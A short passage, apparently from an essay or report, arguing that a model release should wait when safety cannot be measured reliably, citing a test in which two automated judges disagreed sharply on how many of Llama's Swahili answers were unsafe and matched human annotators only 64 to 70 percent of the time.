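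A release should also wait if nobody can measure the result reliably. In Shin and Hwang's test, one judge rated 14.7% of the original Llama's Swahili answers unsafe, and the other rated 55.9% unsafe. On a sample of 50 Swahili prompts, the two judges agreed with human annotators only 70% and 64% of the time. When judges differ this much, Swahili speakers need to read the answers before anyone can say whether the model has passed.
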